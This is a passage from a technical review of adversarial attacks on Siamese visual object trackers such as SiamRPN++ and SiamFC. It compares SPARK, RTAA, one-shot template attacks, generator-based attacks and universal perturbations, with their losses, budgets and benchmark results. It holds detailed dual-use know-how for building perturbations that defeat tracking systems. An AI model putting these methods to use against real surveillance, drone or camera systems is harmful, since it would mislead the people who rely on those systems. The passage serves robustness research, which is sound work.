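Guo and colleagues compared SPARK with attacks that start from scratch on each frame but follow the same schedule of ten and two steps. One was MI-FGSM, a version of BIM that adds momentum from earlier steps. The table shows how many percentage points each untargeted attack took off precision on OTB100, with the mean absolute perturbation in brackets.

| Feature network | Precision without attack | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | SPARK |
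|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.3 | 8.0 (1.24) | 72.1 (2.17) | 68.4 (3.70) | 78.9 (1.04) |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.4 | 6.7 (1.00) | 37.8 (1.07) | 42.3 (1.71) | 54.1 (1.66) |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 4.5 (0.99) | 27.0 (1.10) | 31.9 (1.72) | 29.8 (1.67) |

With AlexNet, SPARK reduces the tracker's precision to 6.4 per cent. BIM comes within 7 points of this without the inherited noise, so most of the damage does not depend on that noise. SPARK's main advantage over BIM here is stealth, because it causes half the distortion. The inherited noise matters more with MobileNetV2, where SPARK beats BIM by 16 points but causes more distortion. With ResNet-50, the network that SiamRPN++ normally uses, SPARK leaves the tracker with a precision of 58 per cent, and MI-FGSM does slightly more damage.

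SPARK did better on VOT2018, where it lowered the precision of the ResNet-50 version by 54.3 points from 72.8. MI-FGSM lowered it by 41.8 points, with more distortion. On the other two benchmarks, Guo and colleagues attacked only the AlexNet version. SPARK lowered that version's precision by 43.6 points from 76.9 on UAV123 and by 38.2 points from 43.5 on LaSOT.

In a targeted attack on the AlexNet version, Guo and colleagues varied the number of earlier increments that SPARK carries forward from 5 to 30. The success rate rose with the number of increments, within a range of roughly 66 to 78 per cent. Distortion also rose, but by a smaller amount with each extension.

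The figures reported for SPARK's targeted attack are not quite consistent. The comparison with BIM and C&W lists a success rate of 78.9 per cent and a mean perturbation of 1.04, the same numbers as for the untargeted attack, while the main results list 74.6 per cent and 1.36. With either set of figures, SPARK has a higher success rate and a smaller mean perturbation than ten-step BIM.

SPARK normally requires the template, which depends on the object the user has marked. Guo and colleagues also tested the attack without access to the template. They ran an object detector on the first frame and took the detected object nearest the centre as the likely target. The untargeted attack still reduced precision on OTB100 by 71.0 points, compared with 78.9 when the attacker knows the template. The guess relies on people usually starting a tracker when the object is in the middle of the picture, and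 on the detector finding that object.

SPARK also normally requires the victim tracker's last predicted box. In another experiment, the attacker ran a separate copy of the tracker on the video, computed noise for the copy's search region and transferred it to the whole frame. Precision fell by 67.7 points. This partly addresses the practical objection that an attacker would have to read the boxes from inside the victim's program. However, the copy had the same parameters as the victim, so the attack was still white-box.

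### RTAA: false labels for scores and boxes

SPARK's objective uses only the scores. *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces RTAA, which also attacks the size and position corrections. RTAA uses the tracker's training loss, which measures how far the output for each candidate box is from its correct label. It adds a false label for each candidate and pushes the output away from the correct label and towards the false one.

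In each frame, RTAA treats the tracker's previous box as the target. Candidates that overlap it enough get the label "target" and the rest "background". The false labels swap the two. For the box corrections, the false label is the correct position and size with a random shift and a random change of scale. If $L_c$ is the loss on the scores, $L_r$ the loss on the corrections, $p$ a correct label and $p^*$ a false one, the objective is

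$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_n \big[L_c(p_c) - L_c(p_c^*)\big] + \kappa\,\big[L_r(p_r) - L_r(p_r^*)\big]$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed weight and the sum runs over the candidates.

The part for the scores turns out to be closely related to the cooling loss. Suppose $L_c$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label. For a candidate labelled "target", the difference between the two losses is then

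$$-\log p + \log(1-p) = -(f^+ - f^-)$$

which is the gap between the raw target and background scores with its sign reversed. For a background candidate, the difference is the gap itself. Raising $L_{\text{adv}}$ therefore lowers the gap for candidates on the previous box, as cooling does, and also raises it everywhere else. There is no floor like the −5 in the cooling loss, so RTAA keeps pushing on candidates that are already wrong.

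RTAA takes $M$ gradient-sign steps like those of BIM, each of size $\epsilon/M$. Jia and colleagues write that the attack minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$, but their update adds the sign of the gradient and so increases it. The update is right, because lowering $L_{\text{adv}}$ would bring the output closer to the correct labels.

RTAA starts each frame from the previous frame's final noise. SPARK in effect does the same as long as it keeps all its stored increments, because they are differences between successive perturbations and add up to the previous frame's noise. However, SPARK usually takes two steps, penalises the change and discards the stored increments after 30 frames, while RTAA takes its full number of steps in every frame, without a penalty or a restart. Those steps can use up the whole budget of ε = 10 even from a clean image, so they could exceed it when they start from inherited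 noise. An implementation therefore also needs a clipping step, which the published pseudocode lacks.

The methods also differ in what they push the tracker away from. SPARK pushes it away from the box it would choose on the clean version of the current frame, which is normally the real target as long as the target remains in the search region. RTAA pushes it away from the last box, whether or not that box was correct. Once the tracker has drifted onto the background, RTAA pushes it off that patch of background, and nothing in the objective stops it from returning to the target.

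In practice this rarely seems to protect the tracker. On OTB100, RTAA reduced the success score of DaSiamRPN, a SiamRPN-family tracker, from 0.655 to 0.050. It reduced the score of RT-MDNet, which classifies candidate boxes and retrains its classifier during the video, from 0.643 to 0.131. Jia and colleagues say RT-MDNet lost less because it has no box corrections to attack. On VOT2018, DaSiamRPN's EAO fell from 0.380 to 0.097. Random noise of the same size lowered it to 0.223, so part of the damage comes from the amount of noise rather than its design.

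Jia and colleagues tested the parts of RTAA separately on DaSiamRPN. Attacking the corrections did more harm than attacking the scores, and attacking both did the most. The attack was also stronger when it started from the previous frame's noise than when it treated each frame as a separate image.

### What the extra steps cost

The 2020 paper gives no timings, but Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) report them for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*. RTAA lowered the tracker's success on OTB100 from 0.695 to 0.038 and its speed from 75.3 to 1.8 frames a second on an RTX 2080 Ti. This network's resistance to SPARK on OTB100 is therefore not a general property of deep trackers.

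Jia and colleagues compared RTAA with earlier attacks on the same tracker. RTAA lowered OTB100 success by 0.658 and precision by 0.878, compared with 0.223 and 0.333 for SPARK and 0.372 and 0.443 for the cooling-shrinking attack. RTAA and SPARK both use inherited noise, so it cannot explain RTAA's lead over SPARK. RTAA also attacks the corrections and uses much more computation per frame. Jia and colleagues do not report how much each attack changed the images, so part of the lead may come from stronger noise.

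SPARK is faster but still misses the 33-millisecond deadline. For the AlexNet version, Guo and colleagues report 62.1 milliseconds per frame in their main comparison and 41.4 in a separate speed test, where the attack took 126.9 milliseconds with MobileNetV2 and 156.3 with ResNet-50. They propose computing the noise on AlexNet and applying it to the larger trackers, which raises the speed with ResNet-50 from 6.4 to 22.7 frames a second. But noise from one network works poorly on another. In their transfer test, noise computed on AlexNet lowered the precision of the ResNet-50 version by at most 7.5 points.

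The accuracy figures do not reflect these delays, because a benchmark supplies the next frame only after the attack has finished with the current one. Jia and colleagues count a target as lost after five consecutive frames without any overlap between the predicted and true boxes. RTAA reached that point after an average of 34 frames on OTB100, 61 on LaSOT and 87 on UAV123. At live speed, 34 frames of OTB100 video would last little more than a second, but RTAA would need 19 seconds to compute the noise for them. At 1.8 frames a second, it could compute new noise for only about one frame in 17 of a live stream and would have to leave the others clean or reuse old noise. Faster hardware would narrow the gap, but neither Guo nor Jia and colleagues tested the attacks on video running in real time.

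### Attempts at faster and sparser attacks

Taking fewer steps per frame saves time. In *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the number of steps on CEUTrack, a transformer tracker that combines colour video with the output of an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. Like RTAA, their attack passes the noise from one frame to the next. It takes ten steps per frame, and further steps did little more damage.

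On the colour frames of the COESOT benchmark, this attack reduced precision from 73.7 to 4.7 per cent, and a single FGSM step reduced it to 7.0. The tracker is unusually fragile on these images, though, since plain random noise reduced it to 21.9. When CEUTrack received both colour images and images made from the event data, the full attack reduced precision to 4.2 per cent, but FGSM reduced it only to 40.5, which was worse than random noise at 37.9. A single step is therefore not a dependable substitute for the full attack. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* (2025) argues that FGSM and its iterative version typically miss the dependence between frames when applied frame by frame, which may explain the difference.

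Recent work has made attacks faster by doing the optimisation before tracking begins. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, attacked AVTrack, a transformer tracker for drones that skips some of its layers to save time. AVTrack ran at 79.5 frames a second without an attack, 4.6 under RTAA and 62.5 under their attack, which uses a trained generator. Their attack also reduced precision on the drone benchmark DTB70 slightly more, from 84.3 to 16.1 per cent, compared with 19.0 for RTAA, and did so with a smaller budget.

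That generator targets the switches that decide which layers AVTrack skips, so its strength is weak evidence of how well it would work on trackers without them. Differences in implementation may also account for part of the gaps in speed between methods. The same comparison gives 11.4 frames a second for a universal perturbation, although applying one should take only one addition per frame, and Jia and colleagues measured almost no slowdown for theirs.

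Other attacks change fewer pixels or frames. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Intensity is Target-Related*, alter only a sparse set of key pixels in the first frame. They find that the strength of noise needed depends on the target's appearance, particularly its visual complexity and number of distinct regions, so their method adjusts how many pixels it changes to suit the target. The attacker doesn't have to compute new noise in time for each frame, but can't correct the noise as the video changes.

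*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) takes a similar approach against trackers based on SAM 2, a predecessor of SAM 3. It computes either one perturbation for all frames in a fixed window or a perturbation for the first frame alone, with default budgets of 8 and 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Neither version needs new gradients while the tracker runs. However, both use later frames of the video during optimisation, so the attacker must have the footage beforehand and cannot attack a live camera feed.

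## Perturbing only the first-frame template

SiamRPN++ compares every later frame with the same template features, so an attacker can alter the template once, before tracking starts, and the change stays in effect for as long as the tracker keeps that template. The attacker doesn't need to know the tracker's latest box or generate new noise every 33 milliseconds. The later frames are also unaltered, which leaves less to detect.

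Perturbing only the template saves more computation on longer videos. Nakka and Salzmann measured the average time the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) took per video. Altering the template took 3 milliseconds, while altering every search region took 4,720 milliseconds on OTB100 and 33,552 milliseconds on the long videos of VOT2018-LT.

A template attack also avoids a problem that *STA* describes for attacks on the target's texture. An altered texture appears in the first frame and all later ones, so the attacker has to stop the altered object from matching itself. In a template attack, the tracker compares the altered template only with clean images of the target, so the attacker just has to break that match.

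An attacker who perturbs only the template must choose the noise without knowing how the target will turn, how its size will change or what will appear behind it, and cannot correct the noise later. The attacker also has fewer values to change, since a template of 127 by 127 pixels has 48,387 colour values, about a quarter as many as a search region.

The attacker also has little control over where the box moves. The tracker compares the same template features with every part of the search region, so changing them alters the scores everywhere, depending on what the image shows at each point. The attacker cannot raise the score at one chosen position alone. The box leaves the target only if something else in the scene matches the altered template better, or if the box corrections, which also depend on the template, go wrong. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021)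 works around this limit by adding a fake target to the search images as well.

### The dual-attention attack

*One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate template perturbation for each video, with a budget ε of 16. The attack has no access to later frames, so it simulates tracking on the first frame. It runs the tracker on a search region around the target, twice the target's size, and ranks all the candidate boxes by score.

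An image classifier gives a wrong answer as soon as the second-best class outscores the best. Raising the second-best candidate's score does not work on SiamRPN, because many candidates near the target are corrected to boxes around the same object, so swapping the top two hardly moves the predicted box. Raising the farthest candidate's score would cause a large error, but the window penalty makes that difficult.

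Chen and colleagues therefore lower a whole group of top candidates and raise a group from further down the ranking. If $f(z^*,x_i)$ is the score of the candidate ranked $i$-th, given the altered template $z^*$, the batch confidence loss is

$$L_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{p} f(z^*,x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=q}^{r} f(z^*,x_i)$$

with $p=45$, $q=90$ and $r=135$. The first number stands for five anchors at nine positions. If the ranking simply followed the distance from the target, the raised candidates would lie two to three cells away. With the window weight in Debian's version of SiamRPN++, they would need a lead of only about 0.1. In practice the ranking also depends on the shape of each anchor, so the groups are less tidy.

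The first attention weight makes the attack press hardest on the candidates closest to the top-ranked one. It multiplies each score in the first sum by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{a + b\tanh\!\big(c\,(d(x_i)-d(x_1))\big)}$$

where $d(x_i)$ is the candidate's distance from the top-ranked one. With $a=0.5$, $b=1.5$ and $c=0.2$, the top candidate has a weight of 2 and distant ones approach 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not give the unit of distance, and it matters. One cell away, the weight is 1.26 if they measure in cells and 0.53 if they measure in pixels.

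The feature loss ignores the boxes and pushes the template's features away from their clean values. If $\varphi_j$ is channel $j$ of the feature map,

$$L_2 = -\sum_{j}\big\lVert \varphi_j(z^*)-\varphi_j(z)\big\rVert_2$$

The second attention weight multiplies each channel's difference by

$$w'_j = \frac{1}{a' + b'\tanh\!\big(c'\,(m_j-m_{\min})\big)}$$

where $m_j$ is the channel's mean value on the clean template and $m_{\min}$ is the lowest such mean. With $a'=2$, $b'=-1$ and $c'=20$, the least active channel has a weight of 0.5 and the most active ones approach 1. This loss does not use the search region at all, so it does not rely on the first frame resembling the later ones.

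The attack minimises $\alpha L_1^* + \beta L_2^*$, where the asterisks mark the weighted versions. Chen and colleagues set β to 1 and choose α between 0.2 and 0.8 for each tracker. They run the Adam optimiser for up to 100 iterations and stop early once the winning candidate comes from outside the original top 45. This stopping condition is modest, since a square box two to three cells off still has an overlap of 0.45 to 0.6 with the target. A longer run might therefore do more damage.

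Adam changes each value by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, at each step. On a scale from 0 to 255, 100 steps would change a pixel by only about 1, so the pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the noise can reach the budget in about seven steps. The published algorithm starts from the clean template, where the feature distance is zero and its gradient is undefined, so optimizing the feature loss alone would require a small random change to the template first.

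### Damage by tracker

The table shows each tracker's scores, in per cent, before and after the attack. R and M stand for the ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 versions of SiamRPN++.

| Tracker | OTB100 precision | OTB100 success | LaSOT success | GOT-10k average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5 → 27.1 | 57.8 → 32.3 | 35.2 → 16.7 | 53.8 → 34.6 |
| SiamRPN | 87.6 → 27.8 | 66.6 → 20.4 | 43.3 → 14.7 | 60.8 → 31.2 |
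| SiamRPN++ (R) | 91.4 → 33.7 | 69.6 → 25.2 | 49.6 → 14.9 | 65.1 → 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (M) | 86.4 → 35.3 | 65.8 → 26.1 | 45.2 → 14.7 | 64.1 → 39.4 |
| SiamMask | 83.7 → 65.0 | 64.6 → 48.1 | 46.5 → 37.1 | 64.4 → 55.6 |

Random noise on the template reduces tracking performance far less. The ResNet-50 version's precision on OTB100 falls to 85.0 per cent, and its success on LaSOT falls only to 48.5.

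In the GOT-10k results, SiamRPN and the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ have identical scores under attack, both for average overlap and for the share of frames with an overlap above 0.5, which may be a copying error. Chen and colleagues also write that SiamFC's average overlap fell by 64.3 per cent, but 64.3 per cent is the share that remained.

The ResNet-50 version loses 64 per cent of its success on OTB100 and 70 per cent on LaSOT, so the attack remains effective in long videos. Once the target has left the search region, the tracker has to find it again with an altered template, so the attack doesn't have to mislead the tracker again in every frame.

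Chen and colleagues describe SiamFC as fairly robust and attribute this to underfitting and to its having, in effect, a single anchor. Its success scores are consistent with that description, but its OTB100 precision falls to 27.1 per cent, the lowest of the five trackers. SiamFC doesn't predict size corrections that the noise could corrupt, which could explain why the attack reduces its overlap less than its positional accuracy.

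They attribute SiamMask's resistance to its extra task of outlining the target pixel by pixel, which they believe makes its features more robust. But when Nakka and Salzmann added noise made for SiamRPN++ to every search region, with a budget of 8, SiamMask's success on OTB100 fell from 64.7 to 16.0 per cent. SiamMask therefore seems to resist this template attack without being robust to adversarial noise in general.

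### What the two losses contribute

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the attack on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, using OTB100.

| Loss | Precision (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4 | 69.6 |
| Batch confidence | 38.8 | 29.1 |
| Batch confidence with attention | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| Feature | 38.7 | 27.7 |
| Feature with attention | 34.3 | 25.6 |
| Both | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Both with attention | 33.7 | 25.2 |

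The weighted feature loss alone causes almost all of the drop in tracking performance. Chen and colleagues make a sound argument for attacking groups of candidates, and the weighted confidence loss works well alone, but adding it to the feature loss lowers precision by only 0.6 points and success by 0.4. They average five runs but report no spread, so differences this small could be due to chance.

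They don't report the time per video. Guo and colleagues' timings for SPARK on the ResNet-50 version work out to roughly 70 milliseconds per step. At that rate, 100 iterations would take about 7 seconds. An attacker with a recorded video can wait that long, but on a live feed about 200 frames would pass before the altered template was ready.

### The Only Once Attack and later methods

A trained generator removes most of that delay. *Only Once Attack* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a U-Net to produce the template noise and leaves the tracker unchanged. It uses two losses, based on the minimum score and the minimum overlap, and adds location and direction offsets to steer the tracker towards a false target. The generator needs to run only once per video. The template generator of Yan and colleagues, also a U-Net, is fast enough for live video, which suggests that this one is too.

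*Only Once Attack* reports a maximum drop of 68.7 per cent. If this is a relative drop, it is about the same as the dual-attention attack's largest effect on OTB100, where SiamRPN lost 69 per cent of its success. If it is in percentage points, it exceeds that attack's largest fall, which was 59.8 points of precision on the same tracker. These maximums give little information about the attacks' typical effects.

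Zhou and colleagues report that their generator works on discriminative and transformer trackers without retraining. The template version of CSA transfers much less well. Nakka and Salzmann found that noise made for the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ lowered the MobileNet version's success only from 65.1 to 61.5 per cent and had almost no effect on SiamFC.

Jiang and Yin (2023), in *Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking*, extend the dual-attention approach to drone videos. They keep a feature loss and a confidence loss, and add a third loss that makes the tracker attend to the background around the target and a fourth term that smooths the noise. Their attack lowers SiamRPN's precision from 79.3 to 25.6 per cent, but lowers the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 only from 79.8 to 54.7 per cent. The general-purpose C&W attack lowers the latter tracker's precision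 to 59.3 per cent, so the specialised losses lower it further by less than 5 points, compared with 22 points on SiamRPN.

The attack's effect depends on the target as well as the tracker. In Jiang and Yin's low-resolution videos, success fell from 42.3 to 12.0 per cent, a much larger relative loss than the fall from 32.9 to 18.3 per cent in videos where the target was fully hidden for a time. Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the target's appearance.

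In the first-frame version of the attack in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, the attacker has the later frames in advance, so they don't have to guess how the target will look. Liang and colleagues attack transformer trackers by altering the search region and leaving the template clean.

### What the attacker gives up

Perturbing only the template can do less damage than perturbing the search regions as well, and the difference depends on the method. For CSA the difference is large, and the limit on pixel changes is not the main cause. When Nakka and Salzmann doubled that limit from 8 to 16, the success of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 under the template attack fell only from 60.8 to 59.0 per cent.

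The dual-attention attack, which optimises the noise for each video, degrades tracking more by perturbing only the template than CSA does by perturbing all the search regions. Stronger attacks on the search regions degrade it further. At the same budget of 16, Nakka and Salzmann's reused perturbation reduces SiamRPN++'s success on OTB100 to 7.0 per cent, compared with 25.2 per cent for the dual-attention attack. RTAA reduces it to 3.8 per cent.

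Long-term trackers are a partial exception. On VOT2018-LT, with a budget of 16, CSA's template noise lowered the F1 score of the long-term SiamRPN++ from 0.61 to 0.28, while its noise in the search regions lowered it only to 0.46. One possible reason is that an altered template affects the comparison whether the tracker uses its small or large search region. But at a budget of 8 the two kinds of noise did about equal damage, and on a long-term version of DaSiamRPN the noise in the search regions did slightly more.

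VOT2018 results can make a template attack seem to need less access than it does, because the benchmark supplies a new template after every failure. Nakka and Salzmann's timing figures imply that the attack altered each of these templates, so the attacker needed access several times per video. At a budget of 8, CSA's template attack on SiamRPN++ took 9 milliseconds per video, enough to alter three templates. The tracker restarted 121 times over 60 videos, or about twice per video, which also gives three templates including the original. At a budget of 16, the same calculation gives about five.

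Outside a benchmark, a user who notices the error and marks the target again also gives the tracker a clean template. An attacker has little opportunity to alter even the first template, because the crop depends on the box the user draws. An attacker who alters the frame beforehand must guess the object and the box, and one who waits for the box must act before the tracker extracts the features. Chen and colleagues expect trackers that update themselves to be easier to attack, because they would learn from corrupted information, but did not test any.

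A defender against a template attack also has only one image to clean. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains separate networks to purify the template and the search regions. If the tracker keeps a fixed template, the template network would need to run only once per video.

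## Perturbations produced by a trained generator or reused across frames

Several attacks alter every search region, since an attacker who alters only the template cannot correct the noise later. They do most of the computing beforehand because optimising new noise for every frame is too slow for live video.

An attacker can train a generator in advance and, during tracking, run it on each frame's search region to produce noise for that region, as the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) does. To save time, the attacker can instead run the generator once per video, on the template, and add the resulting noise to every search region. A universal perturbation requires no generator run during tracking, because the attacker computes the noise before seeing the video and only has to add it to each frame. The attacks described here all use gradients from the victim or a similar tracker during training,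 but not during tracking.

### The Fast Attack Network

Liang and colleagues published the Fast Attack Network (FAN) in 2020 as an attack on SiamFC. It uses the same network for untargeted and targeted attacks but weights the losses differently. Training takes about three hours on one graphics card, and the trained generator needs about 10 milliseconds per image.

SiamFC predicts no size corrections, so an untargeted attack only has to move the peak of its score map. FAN's drift loss has two parts. If $C$ is the set of cells at the centre of the map and $s_p$ the score of cell $p$, the first part is

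$$L_{\text{score}} = \min_{p\in C}\log\big(1+e^{-s_p}\big) \;-\; \max_{p\notin C}\log\big(1+e^{s_p}\big)$$

Minimising the second term raises the highest score outside the centre, as intended. But minimising the first term raises the central peak, which would help the tracker, so the published formula probably has a wrong sign. The published formula could still move the peak, because the first term has little effect on a central score that is already high. The first term's gradient is 0.007 at a central score of 5, compared with 0.5 for the second term at an outside score of 0.

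The second part of the drift loss is one divided by the distance between the central peak and the outside peak, minus a constant, so it falls as the peaks move apart. The position of a maximum changes in jumps, so this term provides no gradient unless the program uses a smooth estimate of the position. Liang and colleagues do not describe one. In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* (2022), Nakka and Salzmann report that they had to write their own version of FAN because its code was not public. In their tests, the distance term worked on trackers like SiamFC but not on trackers that also correct the bounding box.

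For targeted attacks, Liang and colleagues switch off the drift loss and use an embedded feature loss:

$$L_{\text{embed}} = \lVert \varphi(q+G(q)) - \varphi(e)\rVert_2$$

Here $q$ is an input image, $G(q)$ is the perturbation that the generator makes for it, and $e$ is a reference image. The attacker applies the loss both to the template and to the part of the frame where the attacker wants the tracker to go. Both then have features close to those of $e$, so they match each other. Using a real object in $e$ required a conspicuous perturbation, so Liang and colleagues replaced it with random noise.

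On OTB100, the untargeted attack lowered SiamFC's precision from 72 to 18 per cent and its success from 0.53 to 0.15. The altered frames had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.93 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. On VOT2018, the number of failures rose from 48 to 246.

Liang and colleagues also adapted FGSM and PGD to SiamFC, and both reduced success by only 3 per cent on OTB2013, an earlier version of the benchmark. Their conclusion that existing image attacks do not work well on trackers is too general, because BIM, which is almost the same procedure as PGD, lowered the precision of a SiamRPN tracker by 72.1 points in the SPARK experiments. The two studies attacked different trackers, but they also used different objectives. Liang and colleagues' versions only inverted the label of the best-matching region, while the SPARK version also raised the score of a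 rival location.

The targeted results are harder to interpret. On OTB100, the predicted centre lay within 20 pixels of the attacker's path in 42 per cent of frames. Liang and colleagues call this a drop of about 40 per cent, because they compare it with the 71 per cent precision of the tracker on clean videos, but the attack's success rate is the 42 per cent itself. They meant the path to run opposite to the target's real movement, and give this formula for it:

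$$b^{\text{path}}_t = 2b_{t-1} - b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the true box in frame $t$. This path does not run away from the target. It starts afresh from the true box in every frame, so it is never further from the target than twice the distance the target has just moved. If the target moves 10 pixels or less per frame, a tracker that follows it perfectly also stays within 20 pixels of the attacker's path. The experiments may have used a cumulative version of the formula. If they used it as published, some of the 42 per cent could be ordinary tracking.

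### One perturbation for a whole video

Nakka and Salzmann run their generator once, on the template, which takes 8 milliseconds. They leave the template clean and add the resulting noise to every search region. During training, they add the same noise to several search regions from later frames and compute the losses on all of them, so the generator learns to produce noise that works throughout the video.

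They combine CSA's cooling and shrinking losses with a shift loss, which makes the tracker prefer a particular wrong location. For an untargeted attack, this location is a candidate $t$ four cells directly below the centre of the search region. If $p_t$ is its target probability and $r_t$ its four box corrections, the loss is

$$L_{\text{shift}} = -0.1\,\log p_t \;+\; \lVert r_t - r^*\rVert_1$$

The first term raises the candidate's score, and the second makes the candidate's corrections match $r^*$, which describes a plausible box of 64 by 64 pixels. Another loss penalises visible changes, and clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget ε.

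The same noise can work in every frame because the tracker lines up the images. As long as tracking is accurate, the target appears in the middle of the search region at about the same size, so the false location is always the same distance below the target. Nakka and Salzmann found in 2022 that the noise contained an object-like patch at the false location, whereas CSA's noise was concentrated in the centre. Once the box has moved off the target, the patch moves with the search region and can keep pulling the box downwards.

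The table compares precision on OTB100, in per cent.

| Tracker and budget | No attack | CSA, new noise for every frame | Reused noise, cooling and shrinking only | Reused noise with shift loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++, ε = 8 | 91 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 18.3 |
| SiamRPN++, ε = 16 | 91 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 8.0 |
| SiamRPN, ε = 8 | 85 | 51.4 | 66.5 | 25.7 |
| SiamRPN, ε = 16 | 85 | 45.8 | 58.8 | 17 |

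The two middle columns of attack results use the same cooling and shrinking losses, so comparing them shows how much reusing noise weakens the attack. Reuse reduces the attack's effect on precision by 2 to 5 points on SiamRPN++ and by 13 to 15 points on SiamRPN. Adding the shift loss more than makes up for this, lowering precision by a further 36 to 47 points. The training objective therefore matters more here than whether the noise is new. Nakka and Salzmann did not add the shift loss to a generator that runs on every frame, so new noise might do even better with the same objective.

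On the drone videos of UAV123, with a budget of 16, the reused noise lowered SiamRPN++'s precision to 13.9 per cent, compared with 50.4 for CSA on both the template and the search regions. On VOT2018 with the same budget, the tracker restarted 1,669 times and its EAO fell to 0.014. (The text of the paper gives a fall from 0.261 to 0.020 for SiamRPN++, but its results table shows that these are SiamRPN's figures.)

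VOT2018 gives the tracker a new template after each failure, but Nakka and Salzmann kept using the noise generated from the first template. The tracker still failed many times, so the noise did not depend closely on the template used to generate it.

### Why the attack needs both a weaker target and a stronger rival

Nakka and Salzmann trained versions of the attack on SiamRPN++ with different combinations of losses to find out which ones matter. The table gives results on OTB100 with a budget of 8.

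| Losses | Success (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the target's score | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Raising the false candidate's score | 50.1 | 65.8 |
| Cooling and raising | 19.1 | 23.8 |
| Shrinking the target's box and fixing the false box | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| Raising the score and fixing the false box | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| All four | 14.9 | 18.3 |

Cooling the target's score and raising a rival's each lower precision by about 24 points alone, but together they lower it by 67. The window penalty may explain why the combined drop is much larger than the sum. A candidate four cells from the centre needs a lead of about 0.2 to win. If the target keeps a score of 0.95, no rival can lead by that much, because scores cannot exceed 1. If the attack only cools the target, there may be no high-scoring rival. An attack that does both can produce a lead close to 1.

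The losses on the box add less. Fixing the false box without raising its score hardly affects results on OTB100. In the 2022 experiments, this loss lowered the precision of the MobileNet version of SiamRPN++ only from 86.2 to 85.8 per cent, which supports the view that the oddly low EAO listed for it is a misprint.

Nakka and Salzmann also moved the false location closer to the centre and further from it. The last column shows how much higher the false location must score at each distance to overcome the window penalty, calculated with a window weight of 0.44.

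| Distance (cells) | Success (%) | Precision (%) | Restarts on VOT2018 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7 | 54.0 | 330 | – |
| 2 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 1,180 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 1,524 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 1,552 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 1,563 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 1,189 | 0.73 |

The results for a distance of 0 come from the attack without the shift loss. Increasing the distance from 4 to 8 cells makes little difference, even though the lead needed almost triples, so the attack must often produce a lead of 0.6 or more. The attack weakens at 10 cells, which Nakka and Salzmann attribute to the window penalty.

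A false candidate 2 cells away easily gets the highest score but moves the box only 16 pixels at a time. This slow movement barely matters on OTB100, because its videos average 590 frames and a few extra frames on the target hardly change the score. VOT2018 is more sensitive to speed. It has about 21,000 frames and skips five after each failure, so the number of restarts implies that the tracker lasted roughly 13 frames with a distance of 2 cells and 9 frames with 4.

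### One perturbation for every video

In the introduction to SPARK, Guo and colleagues argue that universal perturbations are often ineffective against trackers. They reason that a tracker's output varies with the object in the template, while an image classifier always chooses from the same list of classes.

*A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* describes an attack that adds one fixed perturbation to the template and another, a small translucent patch, to the search region. The patch acts as a fake target and is placed where the attacker wants the tracker to put its box. The altered template contains the same added pattern whatever object the user marks, so the tracker can match that pattern to the patch.

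The victim is SiamFC++, a Siamese tracker that predicts boxes without anchors. For each cell of the search region it produces a score, the distances to the four edges of the box, and an estimate of the box's quality. The attacker trains the two perturbations together as follows:

1. Choose a random video and take two frames from it, one for the template and one for the search region.
2. Add the current template perturbation to the template and the current patch to the search region, with the patch's centre near the target's.
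3. Write false labels that describe the patch as the target. Cells inside the patch get the label "target", and the edges and quality refer to the patch's box.
4. Compute the tracker's usual training loss with these labels, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbations, and move both perturbations a small gradient-sign step to lower it.

After 8,192 training rounds, each with a batch of 96 images, the attacker uses the same two perturbations on every video. The attacker does not need hand-labelled videos for training, because replacing the true boxes with SiamFC++'s own predictions gave almost the same results on OTB100.

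In the tests, the false path ran alongside the real target with a gap of 2 pixels between the boxes. The table shows the average overlap of the predicted box with the real target and with the fake one. The GOT-10k results are for its public validation videos.

| Benchmark | Real target, no attack | Real target, attacked | Fake target, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 0.642 | 0.063 | 0.759 |
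| GOT-10k | 0.760 | 0.153 | 0.840 |
| LaSOT | 0.525 | 0.069 | 0.691 |

On all three benchmarks, the tracker overlaps the fake target better under attack than it overlaps the real one without an attack. The patch should be easier to follow, since it never turns, changes shape or disappears behind something. On the stricter measure of position, the predicted centre on OTB100 was within 20 pixels of the false path in 79.5 per cent of frames and of the real target in 9.2 per cent.

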